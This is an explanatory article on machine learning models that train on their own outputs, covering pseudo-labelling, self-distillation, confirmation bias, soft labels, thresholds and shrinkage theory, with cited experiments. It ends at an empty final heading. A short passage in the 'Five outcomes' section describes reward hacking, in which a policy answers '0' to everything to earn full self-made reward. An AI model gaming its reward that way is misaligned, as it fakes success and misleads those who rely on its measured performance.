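# Confirmation bias and error amplification when machine learning models train on their own outputs

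## What does it mean for a model to train on its own outputs?

A machine learning model usually learns from outside material, such as photographs labelled by people, text that people wrote, or games with a final score. Self-training replaces some or all of that material with the model's own output. A classifier labels new photographs, then learns from those labels as if a person had supplied them. A language model writes several answers to a question, grades them, and learns to write more like the ones it graded highest. Most of the appeal is that model output is much cheaper than human labour. The model sometimes improves, but it can also become more confident in its mistakes, produce outputs that are all alike, or stop working.

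The idea is older than deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the earliest approaches to learning from partly labelled data. In a well-known example, *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) describes a program that distinguishes "plant" meaning a living thing from "plant" meaning a factory. Two clue words, "life" and "manufacturing", were enough to label 188 of 7,538 uses. The program learned further clues from those sentences, labelled the new sentences it was most confident about, and repeated the process. It reached 97.1% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand-made labels.

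Every version of self-training runs through four steps:

1. The model produces outputs.
2. A procedure turns those outputs into a training signal, which may be a label, a target text or a numerical score.
3. A selection rule keeps some outputs and drops others, or gives them unequal weight.
4. An update changes the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that it fits the signal better.

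One pass through these steps is a round, and the updated model usually starts the next one.

### Pseudo-labels and self-distillation

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, for example photographs into "cat", "dog" and "fox". Labelled data are inputs paired with the correct class, usually supplied by a person, and unlabelled data are inputs without it. For each photograph, the classifier outputs a probability for every class, and its confidence is the highest of these. A model is badly calibrated if its confidence does not match how often it is right, as when it is right on only 70% of the photographs to which it gives a confidence of 0.9. Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues (2023) note in *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* that modern deep networks tend to be badly calibrated.

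A pseudo-label is the model's prediction for an unlabelled example, used in place of the true label. Lee's *Pseudo-Label* uses the class with the highest output. In the usual loop, as Amini and colleagues describe it, the classifier first trains on the labelled examples and then predicts classes for the unlabelled ones. Predictions whose confidence clears a threshold join the training set, and the classifier trains again. This repeats until no unlabelled examples clear the threshold. A low threshold lets in many wrong labels, while a high one relies heavily on the confidence scores, which a small labelled sample can distort.

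The update lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs fit their targets. For classifiers and language models this is generally the cross-entropy loss, which for a single target class is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. Suppose a model is given an image of a fox, assigns 0.6 to "dog" and 0.4 to "fox", and "dog" becomes the pseudo-label. The formula treats "dog" as it would a true label, so the loss is 0.51, and the only way to lower it is to raise the probability of "dog".

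Self-distillation means training a new model on the predictions of an old one with the same architecture. In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) describe using the trained model's predictions as new target values, a step that can be repeated several times. The inputs stay the same, and every prediction becomes a target, with no threshold for selecting among them.

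### Generated samples and self-made rewards

A generative model produces whole examples, such as sentences or images. When it trains on its own samples, each sample is both the output and the target. For a language model, which gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, the loss is again cross-entropy, summed along the sample. Developers may keep all the samples, filter them, or mix them with real data, and that choice affects whether training leads to model collapse, a loss of quality or diversity over many rounds. Training on generated text can also happen by accident, when somebody collects it from the web to train a later model.

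Language models can also learn from scores. In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, writes an answer, receives a numerical reward, and is updated to make highly rewarded answers more likely. No one has to write a correct answer first. In the common version for chat models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. In self-training, the policy's own outputs replace these human judgments as the source of the reward. One method samples many answers to the same mathematics question and rewards each answer that matches the most common one. Another has the policy grade or compare its own answers.

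Training on rewards usually comes with a limit on how far the policy may move. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage of training. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log\,(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over answers that the policy gives. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. If the reference model splits evenly between two answers and the policy has moved to 90:10, the divergence is 0.37; at 99:1 it is 0.64. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons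 for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and an unpenalised policy may collapse onto a few high-reward answers. The divergence at 90:10 is 0.37 whether the favoured answer is right or wrong, because it measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

In the objective's exact solution, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose a policy gives one answer 60% and another 40%, and the reward is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The first answer rises to 80% with $\beta = 1$ and to 92% with $\beta = 0.5$. These probabilities are the same whether the reward comes from a mathematician or from the policy's own majority vote. With the vote, training moves probability towards the answer the model already favoured, which researchers call sharpening.

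Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

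where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, relative to the reference model, whose presence in the formula does the work of the KL penalty. The pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly get the strongest push. This weighting turned out to matter: a naive version without it could make the language model degenerate. In the original recipe, people pick the preferred answer. If the policy picks it, DPO becomes a form of self-training, and the loss treats the policy's picks exactly as it would treat a person's.

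### Five outcomes

Writers often use "collapse" or "amplification" for anything that goes wrong when a model trains on its own outputs. At least five different outcomes are possible, one of them good, and a measurement that detects one may miss another.

If a model's errors on a question are random, combining several of its outputs can give a better training target than any one of them. For example, if three independent votes each have a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 78% of the time. Voting doesn't help if all three share the same mistake. *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017) averaged over time instead, taking its targets from a "teacher" network whose parameters were a running average of recent versions of the "student" network being trained. On photographs of house numbers, with 250 labels, the error rate was 4.35%, compared with 9.69%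 when the current network served as its own teacher.

Errors may also persist unchanged. Amini and colleagues point out that if a classifier pseudo-labels all its unlabelled examples at once and then retrains on them, it performs identically to the original. It has learned to reproduce its own answers, including the wrong ones. Accuracy stays flat from round to round, so tracking it doesn't reveal the problem.

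However, a flat accuracy curve can hide a change in confidence. A model that called the fox a dog with 0.6 confidence may do so with 0.95 confidence after retraining, which makes the error harder to correct. Error amplification includes this case as well as the more obvious one, in which errors multiply. A wrong pseudo-label shifts the model, which then mislabels similar examples in the next round. Yarowsky had already encountered a mild version of amplification. His program could withdraw a label when later sentences cast doubt on it, and it corrected most early mistakes, but certain strong clue words could stay linked to the wrong sense. He tried to fix this by widening the stretch of text the program used and by randomly shifting the threshold. To detect amplification, researchers need correct labels from outside the loop and must check both how often the model is wrong and how confident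 it is when wrong.

A model that trains on its own outputs can lose diversity without making any errors. Suppose a model can produce two valid proofs of a theorem and gives each half the time. After some rounds of training, it gives only one. Every answer is still correct, so the loss would show up only in a count of distinct outputs. Losing diversity may still cause problems later, because a selection rule can't pick out better candidates when they are all alike.

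Reward hacking means scoring high on the training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A policy rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer could answer "0" to every question and earn full reward. A typical sign is that the reward rises while an independent test of quality stays level or falls. Reward hacking can overlap with other failures in a single run (the policy that always answers "0" has also lost accuracy and diversity), but the remedies differ. For example, averaging more votes helps against scattered errors but doesn't correct a policy that has learned to answer "0" every time.

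### Confirmation bias in people and in models

Machine learning borrows the term "confirmation bias" from psychology to describe a model's tendency to reinforce its own errors. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, describes it as "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence". In a classic demonstration, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960, the experimenter shows people the numbers 2-4-6 and asks for the rule that produced them. People tend to guess "successive even numbers", try further triplets such as 8-10-12, and hear each time that the triplet fits. If the rule is really "numbers increasing in size", they will not discover it this way, because they never try a triplet that would break the rule they guessed.

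The phrase "confirmation bias" came into use after the experiment. Goranson (2020), in *"confirmation bias" and "written out of"*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, says the Oxford English Dictionary's citation is from 1977 and reports that a 1972 book by Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird contains the concept but not the phrase. Another member of the list, Garson O'Toole, found the phrase in a 1976 doctoral thesis, where it described the behaviour of a model of thinking rather than of people.

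Tarvainen and Valpola applied the term "confirmation bias" to a network that acts as its own teacher. They argued that the network stops learning anything new if its self-made targets carry too much weight. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network predicted. The network becomes more confident in those predictions and harder to change.

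Confirmation bias in both senses involves unearned confidence, but it arises differently. In Wason's task, people became overconfident because of which triplets they chose to test, since the experimenter's replies were all true. In pseudo-labelling, the model supplies its own labels, so it can become overconfident even when the examples are chosen fairly. A confidence threshold can also introduce a selection problem, though it does so through an explicit rule that a programmer wrote rather than unwittingly.

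It is hard to explain why self-training can improve a model. A model's outputs depend on its parameters, its inputs and chance, so no round of training can add a fact about the world that the model and its data did not already contain. Unlabelled inputs do add information (real photographs, for example, show which cases resemble one another), but according to the research that Amini and colleagues survey, they help only when the pattern in the inputs is related to the classes. People used self-training long before they could explain it. *Cross-Task Knowledge-Constrained Self Training* (2009) describes it as fairly popular in language processing despite having little theory behind it. Self-distillation is the hardest case to explain because it reuses the same inputs. Mobahi and colleagues called its success a mystery because the process receives no new information about the task, yet the retrained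 copy is often more accurate on data that neither copy was trained on.

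## Why do models trained on their own labels become sure of their mistakes?

The harm is easier to explain than the benefit, because it follows from the loss. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities with a function named softmax. Only the gaps between logits matter: a gap of zero between two classes gives an even split, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90:10. Under cross-entropy, each training example pushes the logit of class $c$ in proportion to

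$$y_c - p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the model currently gives to the class and $y_c$ is the target, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others.

The model classifies the fox as a dog with probability 0.6, so the pseudo-label sets the target for "dog" to 1. This pushes the logit for "dog" up by 0.4 and the logit for "fox" down by 0.4. If each update moves the logits by the full size of the push, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.77 after the first update and 0.84 after the second. The push weakens as the probability nears 1, but it never changes direction. The true label would have pushed the logits towards "fox" from the start, by 0.6 each.

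The error spreads to unlabelled images that resemble this fox, because an update changes parameters that all images share. Only labelled foxes that happen to look similar can correct it, and correction gets harder as training makes the model more confident. The gap between the two logits is 0.41 when the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, and about seven times as large, 2.94, when the probability is 0.95.

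How much damage this does depends on how many pseudo-labels are wrong and on what weighs against them. Arazo and colleagues make the balance visible by splitting the loss in two:

$$\ell = N_l\,\bar{\ell}_l + N_u\,\bar{\ell}_u$$

Here $N_l$ and $N_u$ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples, and the barred terms are the average losses on each. In one of their experiments, 500 images had labels and 44,500 did not, so the pseudo-labels carried 89 times the weight of the true ones. A network trained on only 500 labelled images misclassified 43.64% of test images. At that rate, about 19,400 of the first pseudo-labels would be wrong, compared with 500 true labels. The network can then lower the loss fastest by fitting the pseudo-labels, including the wrong ones, even if it learns some true labels badly as a result.

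### The 2019 experiments

The experiments of Arazo and colleagues remain the clearest demonstration of the mechanism, although their networks started from random parameters and most image classifiers today start from a large pretrained model. The main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a 13-layer convolutional network (a standard design for images). The network first trained for ten epochs, or passes through the data, on the labelled images alone. It then trained on all the images, and its output probabilities at the end of each epoch became the new pseudo-labels.

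Two extra terms in the loss kept this process from stalling. One discouraged the network from putting every image in the same class. The other encouraged it to concentrate each image's probability on a single class, which raises the probability of whichever class is already most likely, even if that class is wrong.

To track confirmation bias, the researchers measured how certain the network was on the $M$ images it currently got wrong:

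$$r = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c(x_i)$$

With $C = 10$ classes, $r$ is 2.3 if the network spreads its probability evenly, and 4.2 if it assigns 0.91 to one class and 0.01 to each of the rest. Under plain pseudo-labelling, $r$ rose steeply during training, which means the network grew more certain about the images it misclassified.

Arazo and colleagues then added two remedies. Mixup, an existing technique, trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion. The other remedy guaranteed at least 16 labelled images in each batch, the group of 100 images behind a single update. These were the error rates on held-out CIFAR-10 images:

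| Training method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Mixup and at least 16 labelled images | 13.68% | 6.90% |

If mixup blends 70% of the fox mislabelled "dog" with 30% of a truck, the target becomes 0.7 "dog" and 0.3 "truck". A network that puts nearly all its probability on "dog" then has a high loss, so training lowers its confidence. The label is still wrong, however, and with 500 true labels mixup alone left almost a third of the images misclassified. Setting a minimum share of labelled images in each batch changes the balance between the two loss terms. A batch would otherwise contain about one true label; with 16, pseudo-labels outnumber true ones by about five to one instead of 89 to one.

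More true labels per batch did not always help. With 500 labels, raising the minimum from 16 to 64 per batch increased the error from 13.68% to 19.40%, perhaps because the network saw the same few photographs so often that it memorised them.

Plain pseudo-labelling helped with 4,000 labels, since training on those labels alone gave a higher error of 19.26%. With 500 labels it seems to have hurt, giving an error of 52.44% against 43.64% for training on the labels alone. The comparison is rough because the labels-only networks had extra safeguards against overfitting and were tested on different images, but it suggests that pseudo-labelling can become harmful when there are too few labels.

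How well the remedies worked also depended on the network. A Wide ResNet, a different convolutional design with about half as many parameters, still had an error of 29.50% with 500 labels when it used both mixup and the 16-image minimum. Arazo and colleagues found that it failed to learn the labelled images properly while fitting the wrong pseudo-labels. Dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal signals during training, brought the error down to 14.14% when set to 10%, and random colour changes to the images brought it to 10.94%. With 30% dropout, the error was 30.56%. Someone with only 500 labels would have trouble finding the right setting, since these comparisons relied on 5,000 held-out images with true labels.

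### Soft labels and thresholds

*DualFete* (2025), which presents a method for analysing medical images, divides the remedies for confirmation bias into those that reduce confidence and those that actively steer training. Soft labels belong to the first group. A soft label keeps all the probabilities, such as 0.6 "dog" and 0.4 "fox", instead of rounding them to "dog". If the target equals the model's current output, $y_c - p_c$ is zero for every class, so the label doesn't push the model to become more confident. It also can't correct a wrong prediction, because the target still favours "dog".

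Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared soft and hard labels. On CIFAR-10, the model that supplied the first labels was 83.66% accurate, and self-training raised accuracy to 86.85% with soft labels and 85.15% with hard ones. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the starting model was only 63.9% accurate, and self-training lowered accuracy to 62.24% with soft labels and 59.24% with hard ones.

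A confidence threshold instead tries to keep wrong labels out. The loss for an unlabelled example becomes

$$\mathbb{1}\!\left[\max_c p_c \ge \tau\right]\cdot\left(-\log p_{\hat{y}}\right)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the pseudo-label and the bracket equals 1 if the confidence reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 if it does not. With $\tau = 0.9$, the fox at 0.6 has no effect on training. A second fox that the model calls a dog with 0.95 confidence passes, and its label counts in full. As *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2021) points out, most self-training methods set a high threshold, yet false labels that pass it still mislead the cross-entropy loss easily, especially when there are many classes.

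Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues (2023) show the failures clearly in *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning*. They altered MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to imitate three difficulties of real data. They tested several methods, including FixMatch, which predicts a label from a slightly altered image, keeps the label if the confidence exceeds a threshold, and trains the network to give the same answer on a heavily distorted copy.

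In one altered dataset, most of the images were ambiguous digits. Until FixMatch had more than 200 true labels, over 40% of the pseudo-labels that passed its confidence threshold were wrong. With 250 true labels, it reached 71.3% accuracy, while a network that ignored the unlabelled images reached 82.3%. Some of the "wrong" labels were debatable, but the test used ordinary digits, so the loss of accuracy was real.

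Another collection had unbalanced classes, with half of the digits making up only about 10% of the images. A model learns common classes first and predicts them with higher confidence, so they clear the threshold more often and supply more of the next training data. Gilhuber and colleagues found that the selected pseudo-labels repeatedly reinforced the imbalance, making the rare digits even rarer. FixMatch scored 69.0% with 250 labels, while the network trained on labels alone scored 68.9% with much less computing time. FlexMatch, a later method with a separate threshold for each class, scored 74.0%, still well below its score on balanced data.

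Their remaining test shows that correct pseudo-labels can also be useless. In this test, most examples of each digit were near-copies of a few writing styles. The labels that passed the threshold were more often right than on ordinary MNIST, but accuracy levelled off in the low to middle 80s because the network kept training on styles it had already learned. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) describes the same problem with very strict thresholds, which mostly admit easy examples that add little.

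Thresholds work better when the model's confidence is better calibrated. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rescaled the model's logits so that its confidence matched its accuracy, then filtered pseudo-labels by how widely the probabilities were spread. Combined with a sampling scheme that favoured rare classes, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.56% to 88.52%, though the sampling scheme alone reached 87.95%. The rescaling used 4,000 images with true labels, in addition to the 4,000 the model had for training.

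Gilhuber and colleagues got much larger gains by having people label 250 images spread as widely as possible over the data, rather than 250 chosen at random. FixMatch's accuracy rose from 69.0% to 90.3% on the unbalanced digits. On the ambiguous digits it rose only to 78.2%, still below the 83.8% of a network trained on the same 250 labels alone.

### Averaged teachers and second networks

Thresholds and soft labels both rely on the current network's own probabilities. Another approach takes the labels from a different network, such as a teacher whose parameters are an average of the student's own. Averaging evens out scattered errors, but a mistake that the student makes consistently passes into the teacher and returns as a training target. Yao, Shen and colleagues (2022) argue in *CLS* that this coupling lets errors build up and can make a misclassification irreversible.

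Their alternative trains two networks of the same design from different random starting points, each learning from its own confident labels and from the other's. When only one network makes a mistake, the other's labels can counteract it. The method also gives more weight to confident labels and uses "complementary" labels, which name a class that the image almost certainly does not show. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, it reached 91.82% accuracy, compared with 88.29% for FixMatch. Most of that improvement came from the weighting and the complementary labels, which raised a single network's accuracy to 90.24%. The second network added 1.6 points, less than the typical variation between runs. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, it added 2.5 points.

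Two networks that train on each other's labels can also end up making the same mistakes. If they exchange all their labels, including uncertain ones, they may converge on the same predictions, and then neither can correct the other. Yao and colleagues therefore let them exchange only confident labels, but these can still include confident errors. Giving the other network's labels too much weight also reduced accuracy. Even in the successful runs, the two networks' pseudo-labels overlapped more and more as training went on.

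Ding, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Confirmation Bias*, counted the errors in a task where a program matches entries for the same person, place or thing in a Chinese and an English database. Plain pseudo-labelling accepted any pair of entries whose representations were close enough. It let in many wrong matches at the start, and their number grew over the rounds, as did the number of correct matches. To reduce these errors, the researchers required each entry to have only one match, which removed every case of an entry with several competing matches. They also trained several models independently and kept only the matches on which all of them agreed, which greatly reduced the other errors. Agreement can't catch a mistake that every model makes, but the one-match rule still holds in that case because it comes from knowledge of the task.

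### Few labels and early mistakes

A shortage of true labels makes the first pseudo-labels worse and leaves less to correct them with. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, found that as labels become scarcer, FlexMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-10 holds up for a while and then drops sharply.

One experiment to find the cause used a toy problem in which a small network separates points that form two interlocking crescents. The pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, but far less accurate with 2. After the first 25 of 200 training steps, the network made only slight corrections to its pseudo-labels, so early errors largely persisted.

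Wen and colleagues then mixed in better labels, obtained by grouping nearby points, for five epochs at a time. They did this at the start of training or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Averaged over 20 runs, the final network was more accurate the earlier the better labels were added. This fits the idea that early mistakes become entrenched, but it doesn't fully isolate that effect, because the network's own labels are worst at the start and so the better labels also correct more errors then. On four image collections, a method that began with better labels beat its baseline by an average of 7% and took about a third of the training time to overtake it.

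Other methods aim to keep the model from converging too early. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) reports that a teacher trained on few labels converges quickly, generalises poorly and then passes on inaccurate labels. In its own scheme, the student's predictions often differ from the teacher's labels, which keeps both models from converging too early. *Approximately Bayes-Optimal Pseudo Label Selection* (2023) describes self-training as working best when the model has learned enough from the labelled data to label sensibly but still has room to improve.

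### Pseudo-labelling with pretrained models

Pretrained vision models seem to provide the good start that earlier networks lacked. CLIP learned from images paired with text and can classify photographs without further training by comparing them with written class names. DINOv2 learned from images alone. *CW-BASS v2* (2026) reports that in segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel, DINOv2 produces far more accurate pseudo-labels than older networks could. According to *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (2026), the difficulty has shifted from learning visual features to adapting a strong model reliably, and wrong pseudo-labels still cause confirmation bias.

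A good start turns out not to be enough. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, compared methods on six kinds of image task, with between 1 and 80 labelled images per class. These are average accuracies over 12 settings when training adjusted only a small add-on and left the pretrained parameters fixed:

| Training method | CLIP | DINOv2 |
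|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 55.7% | 56.0% |
| FixMatch | 53.7% | 47.6% |
| SoftMatch | 59.7% | 50.2% |
| The model's own pseudo-labels, one round | 54.7% | 52.9% |
| Pseudo-labels pooled from both models | 60.5% | 61.2% |

SoftMatch, which replaces the fixed threshold with gradual weights, helped CLIP but hurt DINOv2. A single model's own pseudo-labels lowered the average here, and raised it by only about one point with another type of add-on. Zhang and colleagues also tried first training DINOv2 on the labelled images and then applying SoftMatch. On all three tasks they tested, this left accuracy lower than training on the labels alone; on textures, it fell from 68.4% to 63.5%. Accurate early pseudo-labels therefore do not guarantee that later ones will be accurate.

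Pooling worked best on average, even though it used every pseudo-label without a threshold. Each pretrained model was adapted in two ways, and each adapted version cast one vote per image. The share of votes for each class became a soft label. CLIP and DINOv2 learned from different data by different methods, so their mistakes overlap less than those of two networks that differ only in their random initialization. For DINOv2, pooling two adaptations of the same model gave 56.7%, and adding CLIP's votes raised this to 61.2%.

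Results vary even more without any labels for the task. In *Stability-Aware Self-Training for CLIP under Cross-Modal Anchoring Mismatch*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from CLIP's own predictions. On satellite photographs, CLIP began at 32.88% accuracy. Four earlier self-training methods raised this to between 48.96% and 75.01%, and the paper's new method raised it to 95.30%. On photographs of aircraft models, CLIP began at 17.58%. Two of the earlier methods lowered this to 16.62% and 15.22%, and the new method raised it to only 18.84%.

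On photographs of birds, only 84.2% of pseudo-labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct, so Liu and colleagues also checked whether each prediction stayed the same from epoch to epoch. Of the least stable predictions, 97.6% were wrong, compared with 7.8% of the most stable. Stable predictions with confidence below 0.9, which a 0.9 threshold would have discarded, were correct 82.6% of the time. However, this check cannot detect errors that the model repeats in every epoch, and confirmation bias produces such errors.

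The older remedies are still used in this setting, often in combination. *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) combines an averaged teacher with FixMatch's use of lightly and heavily altered images, and starts with an equal number of pseudo-labels from each class. Its setting also lacks labelled images for checking, so nobody can measure which version of the model is best or when training has begun to do harm.

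Other recent methods use separate models to rate or supply the labels. In *TRUST* (2025), a frozen copy of CLIP estimates how reliable each pseudo-label is, so the estimate cannot drift as the new classifier learns. *Vision-Language-Guided Pseudo-Labels for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation for Waste Sorting* (2026) still calls confirmation bias the main failure when a model moves to a new kind of image, and uses separate vision-language models to supply the labels. A frozen model's errors stay the same over rounds of training. Where CLIP recognises fewer than one aircraft in five, its labels would mostly teach the new classifier the wrong names.

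## Why can a model improve by learning from its own predictions?

A model that retrains on its own predictions learns no new facts about the world, but it can still improve because retraining changes those predictions. Every learning method is biased towards some patterns, usually smooth or simple ones, so a trained model's predictions fall somewhere between those patterns and its training targets. Retraining on the predictions applies the same bias again. The second model is better if the favoured patterns are mostly true and whatever the first model left out was mostly noise.

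Mobahi and colleagues worked this out mathematically for regression, in which a model predicts a number rather than a class. Their learner picks the function with the smallest penalty among all those whose average squared error on the training examples is within some tolerance $\epsilon$. The penalty might measure how sharply a curve bends, which favors smooth curves. (The "Hilbert space" in the paper's title is the space of functions available to the learner.) The learner fits the original labels in the first round and its own latest predictions in every later round.

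### Shrinking the weak patterns

Any list of training targets is a sum of components, each of them a pattern across the examples. A slow rise from the first example to the last might be one component, and a rapid zigzag another. Each component has a strength $d$, an eigenvalue of a matrix that depends on the penalty and the inputs but not on the labels. If the penalty punishes sharp bends, smooth components are strong and zigzags are weak. Fitting the targets multiplies each component by

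$$\frac{d}{d+c}$$

where $c$ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the squared error.

Suppose $c$ stays at 1, one component has $d = 9$ and another has $d = 1$. Each round keeps 0.9 of the strong component and 0.5 of the weak one. After three rounds, counting the original fit as the first, 0.729 of the strong component remains and only 0.125 of the weak one.

Whether this helps depends on where the truth lies. Suppose the true values consist of a strong component of size 10, and the labels add noise of size 4 in the weak one:

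| Rounds | Strong component (true size 10) | Weak component (true size 0) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the labels) | 10 | 4 | 16.00 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 1 | 4.61 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 0.5 | 7.59 |

Retraining once on the model's own predictions lowers the error from 5.00 to 4.61 because it removes more noise than true pattern. Retraining again raises the error to 7.59 because little noise is left to remove and the true pattern keeps shrinking. The model has gone from overfitting, where it reproduces noise, to underfitting, where it can no longer represent the true pattern.

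Mobahi and colleagues hold the tolerance $\epsilon$ fixed instead of $c$, so their penalty changes from round to round. The targets get smaller each time, so the same tolerance is a larger share of them, which tends to raise $c$. Eventually a function that equals zero everywhere falls within the tolerance, and the solution is zero in that round and every later one. Before that point, the weaker components shrink faster than the stronger ones, so the solution relies on fewer and fewer basis functions, the building blocks that make it up. In a small example with 11 noisy points around a sine wave, self-distillation at first improved the curve, then flattened it too much, and the solution collapsed to zero after four fits.

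Self-distillation helps only when the fit is imperfect. If the tolerance is exactly zero, the learner reproduces its labels perfectly and every round returns the same function. Mobahi and colleagues also proved that any number of rounds before the collapse gives the same function as fitting the original labels once with a different measure of similarity between inputs. Any improvement therefore comes from changing which functions the learner favors, since the extra rounds add no data.

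The theory covers squared error and applies to neural networks only when they are extremely wide. To test whether ordinary networks behave similarly, Mobahi and colleagues repeatedly self-distilled two standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the original training labels fell over the rounds, while accuracy on new images rose and then declined. Earlier experiments had stopped after one or two rounds, before the decline appeared. The same pattern occurred with cross-entropy loss, which the theory does not cover. Stopping ordinary training early, at the same training loss, did not reproduce the results on new images, so self-distillation is not just an indirect form of early stopping.

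Shrinkage removes weak patterns and largely preserves strong ones, whether they are true or false. Random labelling mistakes tend to be spread over many weak components. But if somebody has labelled every fox in snow as a dog, that mistake may follow a pattern that the model learns easily. With $d = 9$, almost three-quarters of the mistake would remain after three rounds, while a true but subtle distinction with $d = 1$ would have nearly vanished. The mistake would then make up a larger share of what the model had learned.

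### Learning from noisy labels

In practice, developers often mix the model's predictions with the original labels. With the old model as teacher and the new one as student, the student's loss is

$$\xi\,\ell(\text{teacher's prediction})+(1-\xi)\,\ell(\text{given label})$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the student's output is from each target. With $\xi = 0$ the student ignores the teacher, and with $\xi = 1$ it ignores the labels, as in the analysis by Mobahi and colleagues.

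In *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, Das and Sanghavi (2023) split the student's expected error into variance, which comes from random noise in the labels, and squared bias, which comes from systematically missing the true values. As $\xi$ rises from 0 to 1, the variance falls and the bias grows. The best $\xi$ increases with label noise, because the teacher's predictions contain less of it than the labels do.

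With very noisy labels, the best $\xi$ can even exceed 1, which gives the labels a negative weight. If the label is 10, the teacher predicts 8 and $\xi$ is 1.5, the student's target is $1.5 \times 8 - 0.5 \times 10 = 7$, further from the label than the teacher's own prediction. Das and Sanghavi call this "anti-learning". The two-component example shows why it can work. These are the total squared errors after one round of self-distillation, again with a true component of size 10:

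| Weight on the teacher, $\xi$ | Error with noise of size 4 | Error with noise of size 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 17.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.35 | 11.10 |
| 1 | 4.61 | 7.61 |
| 1.5 | 5.77 | 6.52 |

Das and Sanghavi found the same tendency in image classification, where they trained a final layer on top of a pretrained network and corrupted 30% or 50% of the training labels. On several datasets, values of $\xi$ above 1 gave better results than values up to 1. When the student learned only from the teacher's predictions, it gained nothing with clean labels, and its gains grew as they corrupted more labels. They also proved that, in a simple two-class model with randomly flipped labels, the student is more accurate than the teacher over a range of flip rates.

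These analyses are less encouraging for pseudo-labelling than they may seem. The label noise in them is random, and the teacher's predictions are cleaner than its training data because it has already averaged over many labels. Confirmation bias concerns the teacher's consistent mistakes, which are part of its statistical bias, and giving the teacher more weight increases that bias.

Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, showed that self-distillation can keep helping beyond a few rounds if training still uses the original labels. They allowed a different $\xi$ in each round of linear regression and chose all the values to suit the final model. In principle, another round then never hurts, because the right choice of $\xi$ leaves the model unchanged.

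Repeated self-distillation can reduce error substantially. For one family of problems, Pareek and colleagues proved that $r$ rounds reduce the expected error above the unavoidable minimum by a factor of at least $0.98r$ compared with the best ordinary model. Here $r$ is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary, so with $r = 100$ the reduction is at least 98-fold. The advantage over a single round also grows in proportion to $r$, but with a much smaller guaranteed constant. On real regression tasks from a public collection, repeated self-distillation lowered the mean squared error by up to 47%.

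The proof requires that the input directions all differ in strength and that the true relationship lie along the strongest one. These conditions fit the shrinkage account, and Pareek and colleagues showed that some version of both is necessary. Their method also chooses the weights by checking predictions against held-out labels, which provide outside information even though each student trains only on the old labels and the previous model's predictions.

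### Scattered errors and clustered errors
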